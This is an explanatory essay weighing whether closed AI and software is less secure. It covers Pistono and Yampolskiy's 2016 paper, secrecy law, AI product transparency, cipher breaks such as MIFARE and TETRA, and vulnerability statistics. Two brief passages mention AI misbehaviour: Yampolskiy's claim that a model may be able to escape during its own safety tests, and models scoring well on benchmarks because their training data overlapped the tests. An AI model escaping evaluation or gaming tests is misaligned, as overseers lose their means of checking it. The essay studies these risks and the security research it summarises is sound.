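# Closed-source AI software: security, secrecy law and independent screening

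## The claim that closed AI code is dangerous, and the terms it uses

Closed-source software, or proprietary software, is software whose owner keeps the source code from outsiders. Source code is the text that programmers write and can read. A program called a compiler turns that text into a binary, the form that a computer runs, and companies that sell closed software usually ship only the binary. Anyone may read, change and share the source code of open-source software. Programmers have argued for decades about which kind is safer, and the argument has spread to artificial intelligence, where several of the leading companies keep most of their work private.

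*Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) argues bluntly against that privacy. Federico Pistono was an independent researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety and cybersecurity. Computer security researchers publish attacks so that others can defend against them. Pistono and Yampolskiy followed this practice and described the conditions under which someone could produce a harmful AI, on purpose or through carelessness. They left out design details that a malicious reader could use. The paper has separate sections on two of these conditions, the absence of expert oversight and secret code.

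### The 2016 argument

Pistono and Yampolskiy begin their argument about code with ordinary software. They write that experts in cryptography and computer security know that closed programs are less secure than open ones and more prone to attack and misuse, though they grant that openness alone does not make a program secure. They call security by obscurity, which means relying on a design being secret, bad practice. They add that intelligence agencies have tampered with closed software and hardware, with or without the manufacturers' knowledge.

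They then turn to AI, arguing that a group that wanted to build a malevolent AI could use closed code to work in "quasi-total obscurity". No board would oversee it, nobody would screen or monitor it, and copyright law, patent law, industrial secrecy or an appeal to "national security" would protect it. They also worry about developers who mean no harm. If a company builds a backdoor (a hidden way in) into its own product, anyone who learns how to use it can get in too. They count the copy restrictions on digital media as this kind of backdoor. They conclude that the very existence of non-free software and hardware puts humanity at greater risk, so people should consider it unethical, though they think a worldwide ban is extremely unlikely.

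In the companion section on oversight boards, Pistono and Yampolskiy compare research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to solve problems in any domain, with human cloning and biochemical weapons, which governments ban or severely restrict. They want a board of AI experts to read each research proposal and decide whether it is standard AI or might lead to AGI. They expect such a board to slow the arrival of an uncontrolled AGI but doubt that it could prevent it. A malicious group would try to keep the board from being created. It could spread doubt, as campaigners have done over climate change, or bribe one small country to stay out of the treaty that other nations signed, since a single exception would be enough for the group's purposes.

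They also admit, somewhat at odds with the rest of their argument, that distributing open AI code widely might let people without much technical skill turn a safe AI into a malevolent one, and they say it is unclear how to prevent this. Historically, more people have worked to fix software than to do damage with it, but criminals and terrorists keep finding new flaws.

The caveat concerns people who use a working AI for a bad purpose, which requires no mistake in the code. They began with a different harm, in which an attacker breaks into somebody's system through such a mistake. Reading and repairing code helps with break-ins, but it does much less against a person who already has a copy of the AI and can ignore every repair.

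Yampolskiy has since made this caveat central to his argument. In June 2024, he agreed on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*) that open source had been "wonderful" for software because a community tests and debugs it. But he said AI was changing from a tool into an agent, and that publishing it now meant giving "open source weapons to psychopaths". He used nearly the same words in September 2026 on another podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), where he also called for a permanent ban on building general superintelligence.

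The paper's one hopeful example, the newly founded OpenAI, has also changed. Pistono and Yampolskiy praised it as a step in the right direction when it was a nonprofit with over $1 billion in pledges. That nonprofit now controls a for-profit public benefit corporation, according to OpenAI Report Card, a campaign site critical of the company, and flagship models such as GPT-5 have been closed.

### Three claims to test

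Pistono and Yampolskiy run together three claims that stand or fall on different evidence:

1. Closed code is less secure than open code.
2. The law shields risky AI development from view.
3. Nobody independent screens that development.

A company could ship closed code with very few flaws, use every available legal protection, and still invite outsiders to examine it. It is also possible for a company to publish all its code without anyone examining it.

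The first claim depends heavily on what "secure" means. *Increased security through open source* (Hoepman and Jacobs, 2008), which Pistono and Yampolskiy cite against obscurity, defines security as the number and severity of the flaws in a system. Exposure is the likelihood of a successful attack, which depends on those flaws and also on who knows about them and how hard they are to exploit. Risk combines exposure with the damage an attack would do. On these definitions, publishing source code does not immediately change security, since it adds no flaws, but it probably raises exposure for a while, since existing flaws become easier to see. Hoepman and Jacobs believe that openness is better in the long run, because more people find and repair flaws and because programmers take more care when strangers can read their work. They also report that academics disagree about whether to publish source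 code, and they restrict their argument to general-purpose computers, where users can easily install repairs.

The claim's other source is the newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, in which Schneier (1999) argued firmly for open code on two conditions: competent people must actually examine the code, and somebody must promptly fix what they find. Schneier saw no reason to think that open code is more secure than closed code when it is first written, because the advantage builds up over years of inspection. Pistono and Yampolskiy's phrase "It is well known" is therefore stronger than either source supports. Their sources support a conditional claim, which can be checked against records of real software.

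The terms in those records are easiest to learn from an example. A photo viewer might set aside room for a caption of 200 characters but never check the caption's length. In the source code, the mistake is one missing line. If someone sends a picture with a far longer caption and hides instructions in the excess text, the computer may run them. The mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can use. It is a *zero-day* while the maker does not know of it or has not yet fixed it.

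Suppose an honest researcher finds the flaw first. She tells the maker privately and waits to publish until there has been time for a repair. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) calls this practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The maker releases a *patch*, a change that removes the flaw, in this case by adding the missing check. The flaw also receives a *CVE*, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so anyone who runs the viewer can look up whether their version is affected.

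If the viewer is open source, the researcher can find the missing line by reading the code and write the patch herself. If it is closed, she has only the binary, but Hoepman and Jacobs point out that she can still find the flaw with a disassembler, which turns a binary back into low-level instructions, or a debugger, which lets her follow the program as it runs. The repair has to come from the maker, though, so there will be none if the maker has gone out of business. Even with open source, a user who downloads a ready-made binary has no direct guarantee that it matches the published source code, and must either build the program herself or trust someone who vouches for the binary.

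Pistono and Yampolskiy cite no legal source for the second claim, and they list four quite different kinds of rule together. "Industrial secret" is their term for a trade secret.

- A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.
- Copyright gives the author of a program control over copying and adapting its text, and leaves the underlying ideas free for others to use.
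- A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in return for a published description of how it works.
- Classification is a government's decision that disclosure of certain information would harm national security, which bars people who hold it from sharing it with anyone who lacks clearance.

A patent normally requires publication, so it is an odd item on a list of things that hide research.

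Independent screening, the subject of the third claim, means examination by people whom the developer neither employs nor controls. The claim covers two kinds of screening. Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted a board that would judge a proposal before the work starts. The other kind is testing of a finished model by an outside laboratory, which Yampolskiy doubts is enough. He said on The Great Simplification that a system may already be dangerous, and able to escape, during the tests that are meant to decide on its release. Evidence that outsiders test finished models would therefore answer only part of the third claim, because it would not address the complaint that no board reviews proposals.

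### What outsiders can see of an AI product

In 2016 it was natural to speak of AI as code. A modern AI product has at least six parts, and "closed" can describe any of them. Its centre is the model, whose behaviour comes from *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download. In 2026 outsiders can typically see the following:

| Part | What it is | Proprietary model | Open-weight model |
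|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | The programs that produce the weights | Hidden | Usually hidden |
| Training data | The text, images and other material the model learns from | Hidden, apart from general descriptions | Mostly hidden; descriptions vary |
| Weights | The learned numbers that determine what the model does | Hidden | Open to download |
| System prompt | Standing instructions the model receives before the user's message | Usually hidden; some companies publish theirs | Visible to whoever runs the model, who can also rewrite it |
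| Agent program | The ordinary software that gives the model tools and enforces permissions | Hidden on the company's servers; open to study where it runs on the user's machine | Depends on who runs the model; open-source versions exist |
| Safety test results | Records of what the model did under testing | Summaries that the developer chooses to publish | Likewise, though outsiders can run their own tests on the weights |

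The two columns differ mostly in access to the weights. The weights of closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude never leave the provider's servers, according to *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, from the newsletter aicentral. Outsiders have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see the outputs. A laboratory that releases weights publishes the finished model but typically keeps the data, code and methods behind it private. A few projects release more. OLMo, from the research institute AI2, comes with its weights, training data, training code and evaluation methods.

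Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, looked at 16 notable releases for its September 2026 survey of open AI. None came with the complete "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, requires before it will call an AI system open source. Mozilla explained that the definition requires information about the training data but not the full datasets. Tech.eu also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together, and calls it unusual.

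Releasing a model's weights also does not predict how open a company is about everything else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 points of disclosure, and the average was about 41. Two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, while three far more influential ones, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. Training data was among the topics that the 13 companies as a group disclosed least about.

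Most companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

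People disagree about what the "source" of a model is. Some say it is the code that trains the model, and others add the training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index. The Open Source Initiative's 2026 article *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* takes the broad view, arguing that people who receive weights without data or code may be unable to fully audit or secure the system they are running. Weights are also a poor substitute for source code because nobody can read them the way a programmer reads a program.

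The first of the three claims therefore fits some parts of an AI product better than others. Training code and agent programs are ordinary software that has missing checks and receives patches, like the photo viewer, so evidence about open and closed software applies to them fairly directly. It applies less directly to a model's weights, which contain no missing line of code for a reader to find.

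A model's internals can also be available to customers without being public. Tech.eu describes Lumen Sovereign, a model that Cosine is training in Britain on proprietary datasets, with banks, defence companies and others taking part in the design. Customers are meant to run it inside their own isolated networks, so they must hold the weights. A bank that did so would have white-box access, meaning it could inspect the system's internals, even if the public never could. Its contract with Cosine would determine how much it could examine and whom it could tell.

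## Secret designs in cryptography

Pistono and Yampolskiy base their claim that closed code is insecure on a rule about military ciphers, which are methods of scrambling messages. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published the rule in 1883. In Hall and colleagues' paraphrase, a cipher system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Its users have to hide only the key, a short value that sender and receiver share and can change. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put the same idea as "The enemy knows the system being used". Modern proofs that a cipher is secure start from that assumption.

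Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a cipher's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. The design may still be secret, as long as the cipher would be just as strong after a leak. Pistono and Yampolskiy don't address this distinction when they write that the principle "shows" closed-source software to be bad practice. Their conclusion needs the further argument that people who hide their designs tend to end up relying on secrecy.

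### Why a secret design is a weak defence

An army that loses a key can issue a new one the same day. If it relied on keeping the cipher machine's workings secret, and the enemy captures a machine, it has to replace every machine it owns. People can also measure the strength of a key, because a key of *n* bits has 2^n possible values and each added bit doubles the work of trying them all. Nobody can put a comparable number on how hard a design is to discover.

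A design is also much harder to keep secret than a key, because every device that uses the cipher contains it. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) describes three ways to get hold of a secret cipher: sign the owner's confidentiality agreement, steal the specification from a company that signed, or extract it from a device. If any of these succeeds even once, it can end the secrecy for every user.

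Confidentiality rules also keep out researchers who would normally report the flaws they find. A university cryptographer is unlikely to steal a specification, and if she signs an agreement to see it, she can't publish her findings. A spy agency is willing to steal the specification and has no need to publish. Users can end up relying on a cipher that their enemies have studied and nobody on their own side has checked.

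### The MIFARE Classic card

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless chip card from NXP Semiconductors. In 2008 people used it to pay for public transport in London and the Netherlands and to open office doors. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans et al., 2008) cites NXP's estimate that about 200 million were in use, some 85% of the market for such cards. The card and reader authenticate each other with a 48-bit key, then encrypt their communication with CRYPTO1, a cipher whose design NXP kept secret.

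Two groups worked out the cipher by different routes. Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz sliced the chip open, photographed it under a microscope and recovered part of the cipher from the pictures. Garcia and colleagues, at Radboud University in Nijmegen, built a device for about €40 that impersonated a card, and connected it to a reader whose key they had set. The reader produced the same supposedly random numbers after every restart, so they could repeat an exchange with only one bit changed. When the change altered the first encrypted bit, they knew that the changed bit fed into the cipher's output. They mapped the circuit this way without opening a chip, helped by educated guesses from another NXP cipher whose description was already on the internet.

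CRYPTO1 was poorly designed. It keeps its internal state in a row of 48 bits but computes each bit of output from only 20 of them, at every second position. An attacker can therefore work on the odd and even positions separately, which takes far less computation than trying all 2^48 keys (about 281 trillion). Garcia and colleagues recovered the secret key from one or two attempted logins at a genuine reader, without a card, in under a second on an ordinary computer. An eavesdropper could decrypt a whole exchange between card and reader and clone the card. The attacks worked on the real London and Dutch systems, although transport operators also had central computers that checked for cloned cards.

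Radboud University announced the flaw in the MIFARE Classic on 7 March 2008. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop publication of the paper, but the judge ruled against the company on 18 July, and the researchers presented their work at a conference later that year (Radboud University, *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*, 2008). An injunction might have given the operators more time, since Nohl and Plötz had held back some of their details. It would also have left everyone who ran a MIFARE door lock unable to check how bad the problem was.

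### Police radio

TETRA is a radio standard used around the world by police, emergency services, armed forces and the operators of railways, pipelines and power grids. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued it in 1995. Most of the specification was public, but its four ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, were secret. Manufacturers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to get them and had to protect their radios against reverse engineering.

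Meijer and colleagues at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted three of the four ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. They broke in through a programming mistake in the radio's command interface and found the ciphers in an encrypted module. The chip took slightly longer to decrypt when part of a lookup table was missing from its fast memory. By removing pieces of the table from that memory and timing thousands of runs, they worked out the key that protected the module.

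TEA1, the cipher for general use, accepts an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before encrypting and uses only those. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, and the researchers tried them all in about 52 seconds on a gaming graphics card. Searching every 80-bit key at the same speed would take 2^48 times as long, or roughly 460 million years. The attacker only has to listen, and can also decrypt old recordings.

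Meijer and colleagues call the weakening obviously deliberate. In a statement on 24 July, ETSI (2023) rejected the word "backdoor" and said that export-control rules determined the strength of the encryption. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, was franker in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said that a cipher with a true 80-bit key would not have been exportable, and that the designers had "some assistance from some government authorities". Even the TETRA project group learned of the shortened key only when the designers delivered the cipher. ETSI says the manufacturers knew. Customers could not look it up, because the confidentiality agreement covered the key's real strength as well as the design.

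One of the two flaws that the researchers rated critical could have been found from public documents, but nobody reported it for more than 20 years. TETRA encrypts a message by combining it with a stream of bits generated from the key and the time. Using the same stream for two messages can expose both. Radios take the time from base-station broadcasts that carry no proof of origin, so an attacker who poses as a base station can set a radio's clock back and make it reuse an old stream. The published standard tells radios to accept the new time.

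Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secrecy around the rest of TETRA discouraged researchers. The episode also fits Schneier's warning that open material helps only if competent people examine it. But the closed equipment certainly made the flaw harder to demonstrate, because the team had to buy a Motorola base station that came without encryption and install TEA1 on it themselves.

TETRA also disguises the identity of each radio. Meijer and colleagues broke that protection with a 16-second search, which they could devise only after extracting the hidden algorithm. Murgatroyd was therefore only partly right when he told Zero Day that, apart from TEA1, all the flaws lay in the open protocol and not in the secret algorithms.

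After the extraction, Meijer and colleagues learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had already received TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source. The Bochum group had also noticed the weakness in TEA1 but did not intend to publish it. The algorithms had thus got out twice, through a leak and an extraction, but users of TEA1 would not have learned of the weakness if Meijer's team had also kept quiet.

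ETSI's later decision to publish its ciphers is the best evidence that it came to doubt the policy. It had already written three replacement ciphers, TEA5 to TEA7, and kept them secret too, on what Murgatroyd called the strong recommendation of governments. When asked why ETSI did not publish them, Murgatroyd answered, "I don't know." In October 2023 the committee agreed by full consensus to publish every TETRA radio cipher, old and new. In November, ETSI (2023) explained that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s, and that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a cipher is widely used.

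Publication also let outsiders study TEA3, which contains a substitution table that turns two different inputs into the same output. Meijer and colleagues found this odd enough to advise against using the cipher until someone had analysed it. British government cryptographers had told Murgatroyd that it was harmless, but nobody outside could check this while the cipher was secret. Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Bochum, called the table very poorly done but could not see how to exploit it. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* examines TEA3 in detail and notes that earlier secret ciphers in ETSI standards, including A5/1, had also turned out weak.

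Publishing a design does not fix the radios already in use. TEA1 can't be strengthened without breaking compatibility, and moving a network to another cipher means updating or replacing every device on it. The old and new ciphers can't run side by side securely during the change. ETSI therefore recommended end-to-end encryption, an extra layer that only the sender and receiver can remove. The design of that encryption was also secret, and intelligence agencies and special forces were already using it.

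Midnight Blue examined that layer next, after being scammed over a Motorola device, according to the WHY2025 talk description *The WHY, the How, the What. An assessment of TETRA End-to-end* (2025). The team extracted one popular version from a Sepura radio and spent about a year on the research. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) lists six findings. One option in the Sepura product uses AES, a sound, published American standard that cryptographers have studied for decades, but the closed product weakens it by cutting the 128-bit key to 56 bits. The team also found that ETSI's repair for the clock attack did not work. A third finding affects networks that support TEA1 alongside a stronger cipher. They use the same network key for both, so an attacker can recover it through TEA1 and decrypt the better-protected traffic.

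### Tampering by intelligence agencies

Pistono and Yampolskiy remark that intelligence agencies have tampered with closed products, with or without the makers' knowledge. TEA1 comes close to a case where the makers knew, since government authorities helped with the design and the manufacturers knew about the short key. Meijer and colleagues also point to Crypto AG, a cipher machine supplier that the American and West German intelligence services secretly bought.

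However, published designs have probably been tampered with too. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that computers use to make keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which multiplying a point by a number is easy but undoing the multiplication is practically impossible. At each step the generator holds a secret number *s*, and derives its output from *s*Q and its next secret number from *s*P.

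Whoever chose the points could have arranged that P = *d*Q and kept *d*. That person could then recover *s*Q from an output (the generator drops 16 bits, which leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try) and multiply it by *d* to get *s*P, which gives the next secret number and with it every later output.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out this possibility at a conference in August 2007, about a year after publication. They could not tell whether anyone held *d*, and they accused nobody. In 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had worked to weaken encryption standards, and suspicion fell on Dual_EC. NIST advised against using it that September and dropped it from its recommendations in 2014. Outsiders had spotted the trapdoor early because the design was public, but some products kept using Dual_EC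 for six years after the warning, so Schneier's other condition, that somebody must promptly fix what reviewers find, was not met.

A similar weakness went unnoticed in a closed product from Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software that runs its NetScreen firewalls, in versions going back to 2012. Stephen Checkoway and other researchers compared old and new binaries and found that ScreenOS used Dual_EC with Juniper's own Q, which somebody had replaced with a different one. Juniper had said that a second generator would scramble Dual_EC's output before anyone saw it, but because of a programming mistake the second generator never ran. Whoever chose the new Q could probably decrypt customers' traffic.

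Juniper is better evidence about inspection than about intelligence agencies, because no one has publicly proved who made the change. The binaries were always available, and outsiders reverse-engineered them within days of learning there was something to find. Juniper's own engineers had the source code and missed the change for about three years. In an open project, the new value of Q would have appeared in the public record of changes, although somebody would still have had to ask why it was there.

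The remark about tampering is true, but openness did not prevent tampering with Dual_EC. Openness did let outsiders raise the alarm after about a year, whereas 28 years passed between the TETRA standard and the publication of TEA1's weakness. These are only the cases that came to light, so they don't show how often agencies tamper with open or secret products.

### What hiding a design is worth

Hall and colleagues, who favour transparency, concede that the intuition behind secrecy is "in a technical sense *correct*". If a company builds in the best protections it can and then hides how the system works, an attacker has to do extra work before looking for a flaw. The TETRA research supports this. A skilled team had to chain several separate flaws to extract the ciphers, and it avoided radios that seemed to have the ciphers built into the chip because taking those apart would have required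 far more time and money. TEA2 even suggests that a secret design can be good. After the cipher had been secret for more than two decades, Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in the cipher itself, though the clock attack works against it too.

The phrase "security by obscurity" covers two practices. A company can use secrecy as one measure among several, which Kerckhoffs' principle permits, or as its main protection, which the principle rules out. Buyers usually can't tell which practice a product relies on. TEA1 and TEA2 came from the same standards body under similar secrecy, and customers could not see that TEA1 was far weaker than its stated key length implied.

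Some arrangements combine some of the benefits of secrecy and open review. NIST chooses new ciphers through competitions in which every candidate must publish a full description, and companies then use the winners in products whose other workings stay private. Kim Zetter, the journalist who interviewed Murgatroyd, suggested that independent experts could examine a secret cipher and publish their findings after a delay for repairs, while the cipher stayed secret. Murgatroyd saw nothing wrong with the idea, though the public would still have to rely on whoever picked the experts.

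### From ciphers to large programs

A cipher is small and has a precise job. TEA1's workings fit in a diagram or two, and cryptographers agree on the test of success, which is that no attack should be much faster than trying every key. If reviewers find a serious weakness, users can switch to another cipher. Review doesn't guarantee a good result. Hall and colleagues mention SIKE, a leading candidate for quantum-resistant encryption, which a newly published attack broke. But years of failed attacks on an unchanging design are good reason to trust it.

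A large program, by contrast, has no key that can hold all the secrecy, because its safety depends on the absence of mistakes in perhaps millions of lines of code, and there are always some mistakes. Hall and colleagues add that nobody can write a single specification of what "secure" means for a complicated system, so reviewers have no fixed target to test against. Programs also change constantly, so a review is little help in judging code written after it.

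Every large program, open or closed, would fail Kerckhoffs' test if it were applied strictly, because an enemy who obtains the source code will find something useful in it. The principle is still good advice for a company building an agent program, which should assume that attackers will learn how its permission checks work. But it can't settle whether an open program has fewer dangerous flaws than a closed one. That requires vulnerability counts from ordinary software.

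## Open and closed software compared: a model and the measurements

Opening a program's source code helps both the people who repair its flaws and the people who exploit them, so its effect on security depends on who gains more. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, argued that both sides gain equally under the standard assumptions about software testing.

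### A model in which openness makes no difference

Testers find the easiest flaws first, and then progress slows. In Anderson's model, if testers fix each flaw as soon as they find it, then after *t* hours of testing they find new flaws at a rate of about K/t per hour, where K depends on the quality of the original code. With K = 100, testers find about one flaw an hour after 100 hours, and one every 100 hours after 10,000 hours.

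The formula comes from giving each flaw its own rate *r*, the chance per hour that testing will hit it. A flaw survives *t* hours with probability e^(−rt), so on average it adds r·e^(−rt) to the rate of new discoveries. Anderson argues that in a well-tested program the flaws are spread evenly over the scale of difficulty, with about as many that take 1,000 to 10,000 hours to find as take 10,000 to 100,000. The density of flaws at rate *r* is then K/r. Multiplying this density by r·e^(−rt) gives K·e^(−rt), and adding that up over all rates gives K/t.

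If reading the source code lets everyone find flaws L times faster, the defenders' t hours do the work of Lt hours on closed code, so someone without the source would find new flaws at a rate of only K/(Lt). But an attacker who also reads the source works L times faster, which brings the rate back to L·K/(Lt) = K/t. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, cites an estimate that L is between 3 and 5 for mature software. With L = 4 and K = 100, defenders who spend 10,000 hours on open code leave flaws that would each take 400 hours to find in a binary. An attacker with the source finds one in 100 hours, the same time it would take if the code were closed to both sides.

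The factors cancel only if the code was open from the start. If a company publishes its code after 10,000 hours of closed testing, the time an attacker needs to find a flaw drops at once from 100 hours to 25. Another 90,000 hours of open testing would raise it to about 925 hours, close to the 1,000 expected if the code had stayed closed. This fits Hoepman and Jacobs' view that publication temporarily raises exposure. It doesn't support their belief that openness improves security in the long run, unless open code starts out better (a smaller K) or gets more hours of testing.

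### A million rare flaws

A year earlier, Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* gave a bleaker example. In it, a large program such as Windows 2000 has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing on average to find. The attacker has a day job and can spend 1,000 hours a year looking. The defender has the full source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together amount to 10 million hours of testing a year.

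In a year the attacker finds about one flaw (a million flaws times 1,000 hours, divided by a billion hours). The defender finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the attacker's flaw. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 flaws and 10%, but his inputs produce the lower figures, which strengthen his point.) Finding half of the flaws would take about 690 million hours, or 69 years at the defender's pace. A year of fixing lengthens the attacker's average search from 1,000 hours to 1,010.

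In this example, the effects of openness on the attacker and the defender do not cancel out. If reading the source triples everyone's speed, the defender finds 3% of the flaws instead of 1%, but the attacker needs about 340 hours instead of 1,010. The K/t formula assumes that testing has already removed the easy-to-find flaws, but this example had none to begin with.

The result reverses when defenders search thoroughly. If they spend a billion hours, closed testing removes 63% of the flaws and the attacker must then search for about 2,700 hours, while open testing removes 95% and the attacker must search for about 6,700. This may be why cryptographers, who study small ciphers for years, are confident about openness.

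Anderson mentions three ways out of this problem. Perhaps only 1% of the flaws matter for security, though an attacker could offset that with 100 helpers. A single change, such as a better compiler, may remove thousands of similar flaws at once. Or engineers can make the security-critical part small enough to find all its flaws, but software companies resist this because it makes applications harder to write.

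### What tips the balance

Anderson's later paper adds "in an ideal world" to its title, and most of it is about how real conditions differ from that ideal. One difference favours closed code, because a vendor can read its own source while attackers have only the binary. Anderson thinks this advantage soon disappears, because a few dozen employees test a product for some months and then tens of thousands of outside users test it without the source. This assumes that ordinary use finds flaws about as well as skilled searching, hour for hour, but he concedes elsewhere that hostile testers are often far better at finding flaws than friendly ones. A vendor that keeps skilled people searching its source after release could stay ahead of attackers for a long time.

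Vendors also have reasons not to fix the flaws they find. A patch undermines earlier claims that a product is unbreakable. Anderson's team had long seen security companies keep quiet about flaws and ship repairs only when publicity forced them to. One company used up a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame. Users of open code can at least write the repair themselves.

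But open code often has nobody assigned to review it. Testing is boring, and volunteers mostly fix the failures that annoy them. Anderson doubts that the Linux community would study smartcard drivers as closely as a hostile government might. Obscure proprietary products can be neglected too. Banks used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and hardly anyone outside the industry examined them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

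Late patches can hurt open or closed software. Anderson cites an older study in which IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. Customers may then put off installing a patch because it could break something else. Most network attacks at the time used flaws that already had a patch, and an attacker can learn about a flaw by reading its patch.

### The early comparisons

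Anderson asked for data to settle which of these effects matter most. He noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. Under his model, the extra users should have made Windows much more reliable, so he guessed that Linux had better code or better testers. His guess assumes that reported flaws are a fair sample of all flaws.

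*Software Vulnerabilities* (Sridhar, Altinkemer and Rees, 2005), a Purdue University study, compared flaws in open and proprietary operating systems, mostly from 2001 to 2004. It used complete dates for about 450 flaws and estimated the missing discovery dates for another 170. On average, open-source developers released a patch in 34.3 days and proprietary vendors in 38.9. Without the estimated dates the gap was wider, at 33.8 days against 42.4. New flaws appeared at almost the same rate, one every 4.6 days for open systems and every 4.8 for proprietary ones.

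They concluded that the case for open source did not hold up. But Linux had under 3% of the desktop market, so equal counts from such unequal numbers of users are weak evidence of which code was better.

*Vulnerabilities and Risk Management of Open Source Software* (Altinkemer, Rees and Sridhar, 2006), a longer version of the study, broke the flaws down by type. Open-source developers were faster on high-severity flaws (34 days against 42) and slower on flaws that expose confidential information (47 days against 36). Both differences passed only a lenient statistical test, with a 10% chance of a false alarm each time, and the paper ran ten such comparisons, so one false alarm would be unsurprising.

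Guido Schryen did the most careful of the early comparisons. He matched widely used programs by function, eight of them open and nine closed. Schryen (2009), in *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software*, found no significant difference in how severe the published flaws were. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, added data on patches. He counted the flaws that the public catalogue listed for each program from its release to January 2009:

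| Type of program | Closed source | Open source |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Internet Explorer 7: 74 | Firefox 2: 167 |
| Email | Outlook Express 6: 23 | Thunderbird 1: 110 |
| Web server | IIS 5: 83 | Apache 2: 80 |
| Office | Microsoft Office 2003: 99 | OpenOffice 2: 19 |
| Database | Oracle 10g: 63; DB2 v8: 13 | MySQL 5: 33; PostgreSQL 8: 25 |
| Operating system | Windows 2000: 358; Windows XP: 297; Mac OS X: 300 | Red Hat Linux 4: 264; Debian 3.1: 207 |

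Neither open nor closed software does consistently better in the table, and Schryen warns against using it to rank the programs, because they differ in size and in how many people search them for flaws. In 12 of the 17 programs, the number of published flaws grew at a steady rate. If K/t held and the search effort stayed constant, the growth would have slowed. Either people searched harder each year or, as in the example with a million flaws, they had found only a small fraction of the flaws.

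The median severity was 5.7 for open programs and 6.8 for closed ones, on the usual scale from 0 to 10. The typical open program had 30% of its flaws in the highest severity category, compared with 46% for the typical closed one. Schryen reported that neither gap was statistically significant, but the second came close (p = 0.06), and a test on 17 programs can easily miss a real difference.

The patch data varied more by company. The median share of published flaws left unpatched was 17.6% for open programs and 30.4% for closed ones. Microsoft had left only 4% of the flaws in Office unpatched, but about a third of those in its operating systems and two thirds of those in its browser and email program. Every open program had between 12% and about 26% of its flaws unpatched. Schryen concluded that the vendor's policy matters more than whether the code is open, although openness seemed to prevent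 "extremely bad" patching.

### Why vulnerability counts mislead

All these studies counted published flaws. A program may have a high count because it has many flaws, because many people look for them, or because its maker reports everything.

Software makers have a lot of freedom over which flaws they report. If a closed vendor's employees find a flaw, the company can fix it in a routine update without mentioning it, and outsiders will learn of it only if someone compares the old and new binaries. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, took the opposite approach in February 2024, when they began assigning CVE numbers themselves and decided to give one to almost any repair that might affect security. The yearly total rose from a few hundred to several thousand, mainly because of the new policy.

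Open projects also fix flaws quietly. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) describes open-source projects that merge some security fixes through private channels to avoid alerting attackers. The code stays public, so a change that nobody discussed on the public mailing lists can stand out. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) covers open-source flaws with unusually long histories. For 21 of them, developers had published the patch an average of 962 days before anyone disclosed the flaw. An attacker who read the patch would have had, on average, more than two years to exploit the flaw before users learned that they needed to update. These are extreme cases, but quiet fixes are riskier in open code than in closed code because anybody can read them.

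Submissions to the CVE catalogue rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to an American government figure cited in FOSS Force's *Open source speeds up application development*, an October 2026 opinion piece by Moshe Bar, the head of a security company. Bar thinks open source may only be getting easier to measure, partly because AI tools can search all of its code. Undiscovered flaws are not counted, and closed code probably has more of them.

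Bar also points out that it is hard to say which products are closed. Oracle's July 2026 update had 1,448 patches, some of which fixed third-party components in its products. Most proprietary programs contain open-source libraries, so the same flaw can be counted against both open and closed software.

### Later measurements

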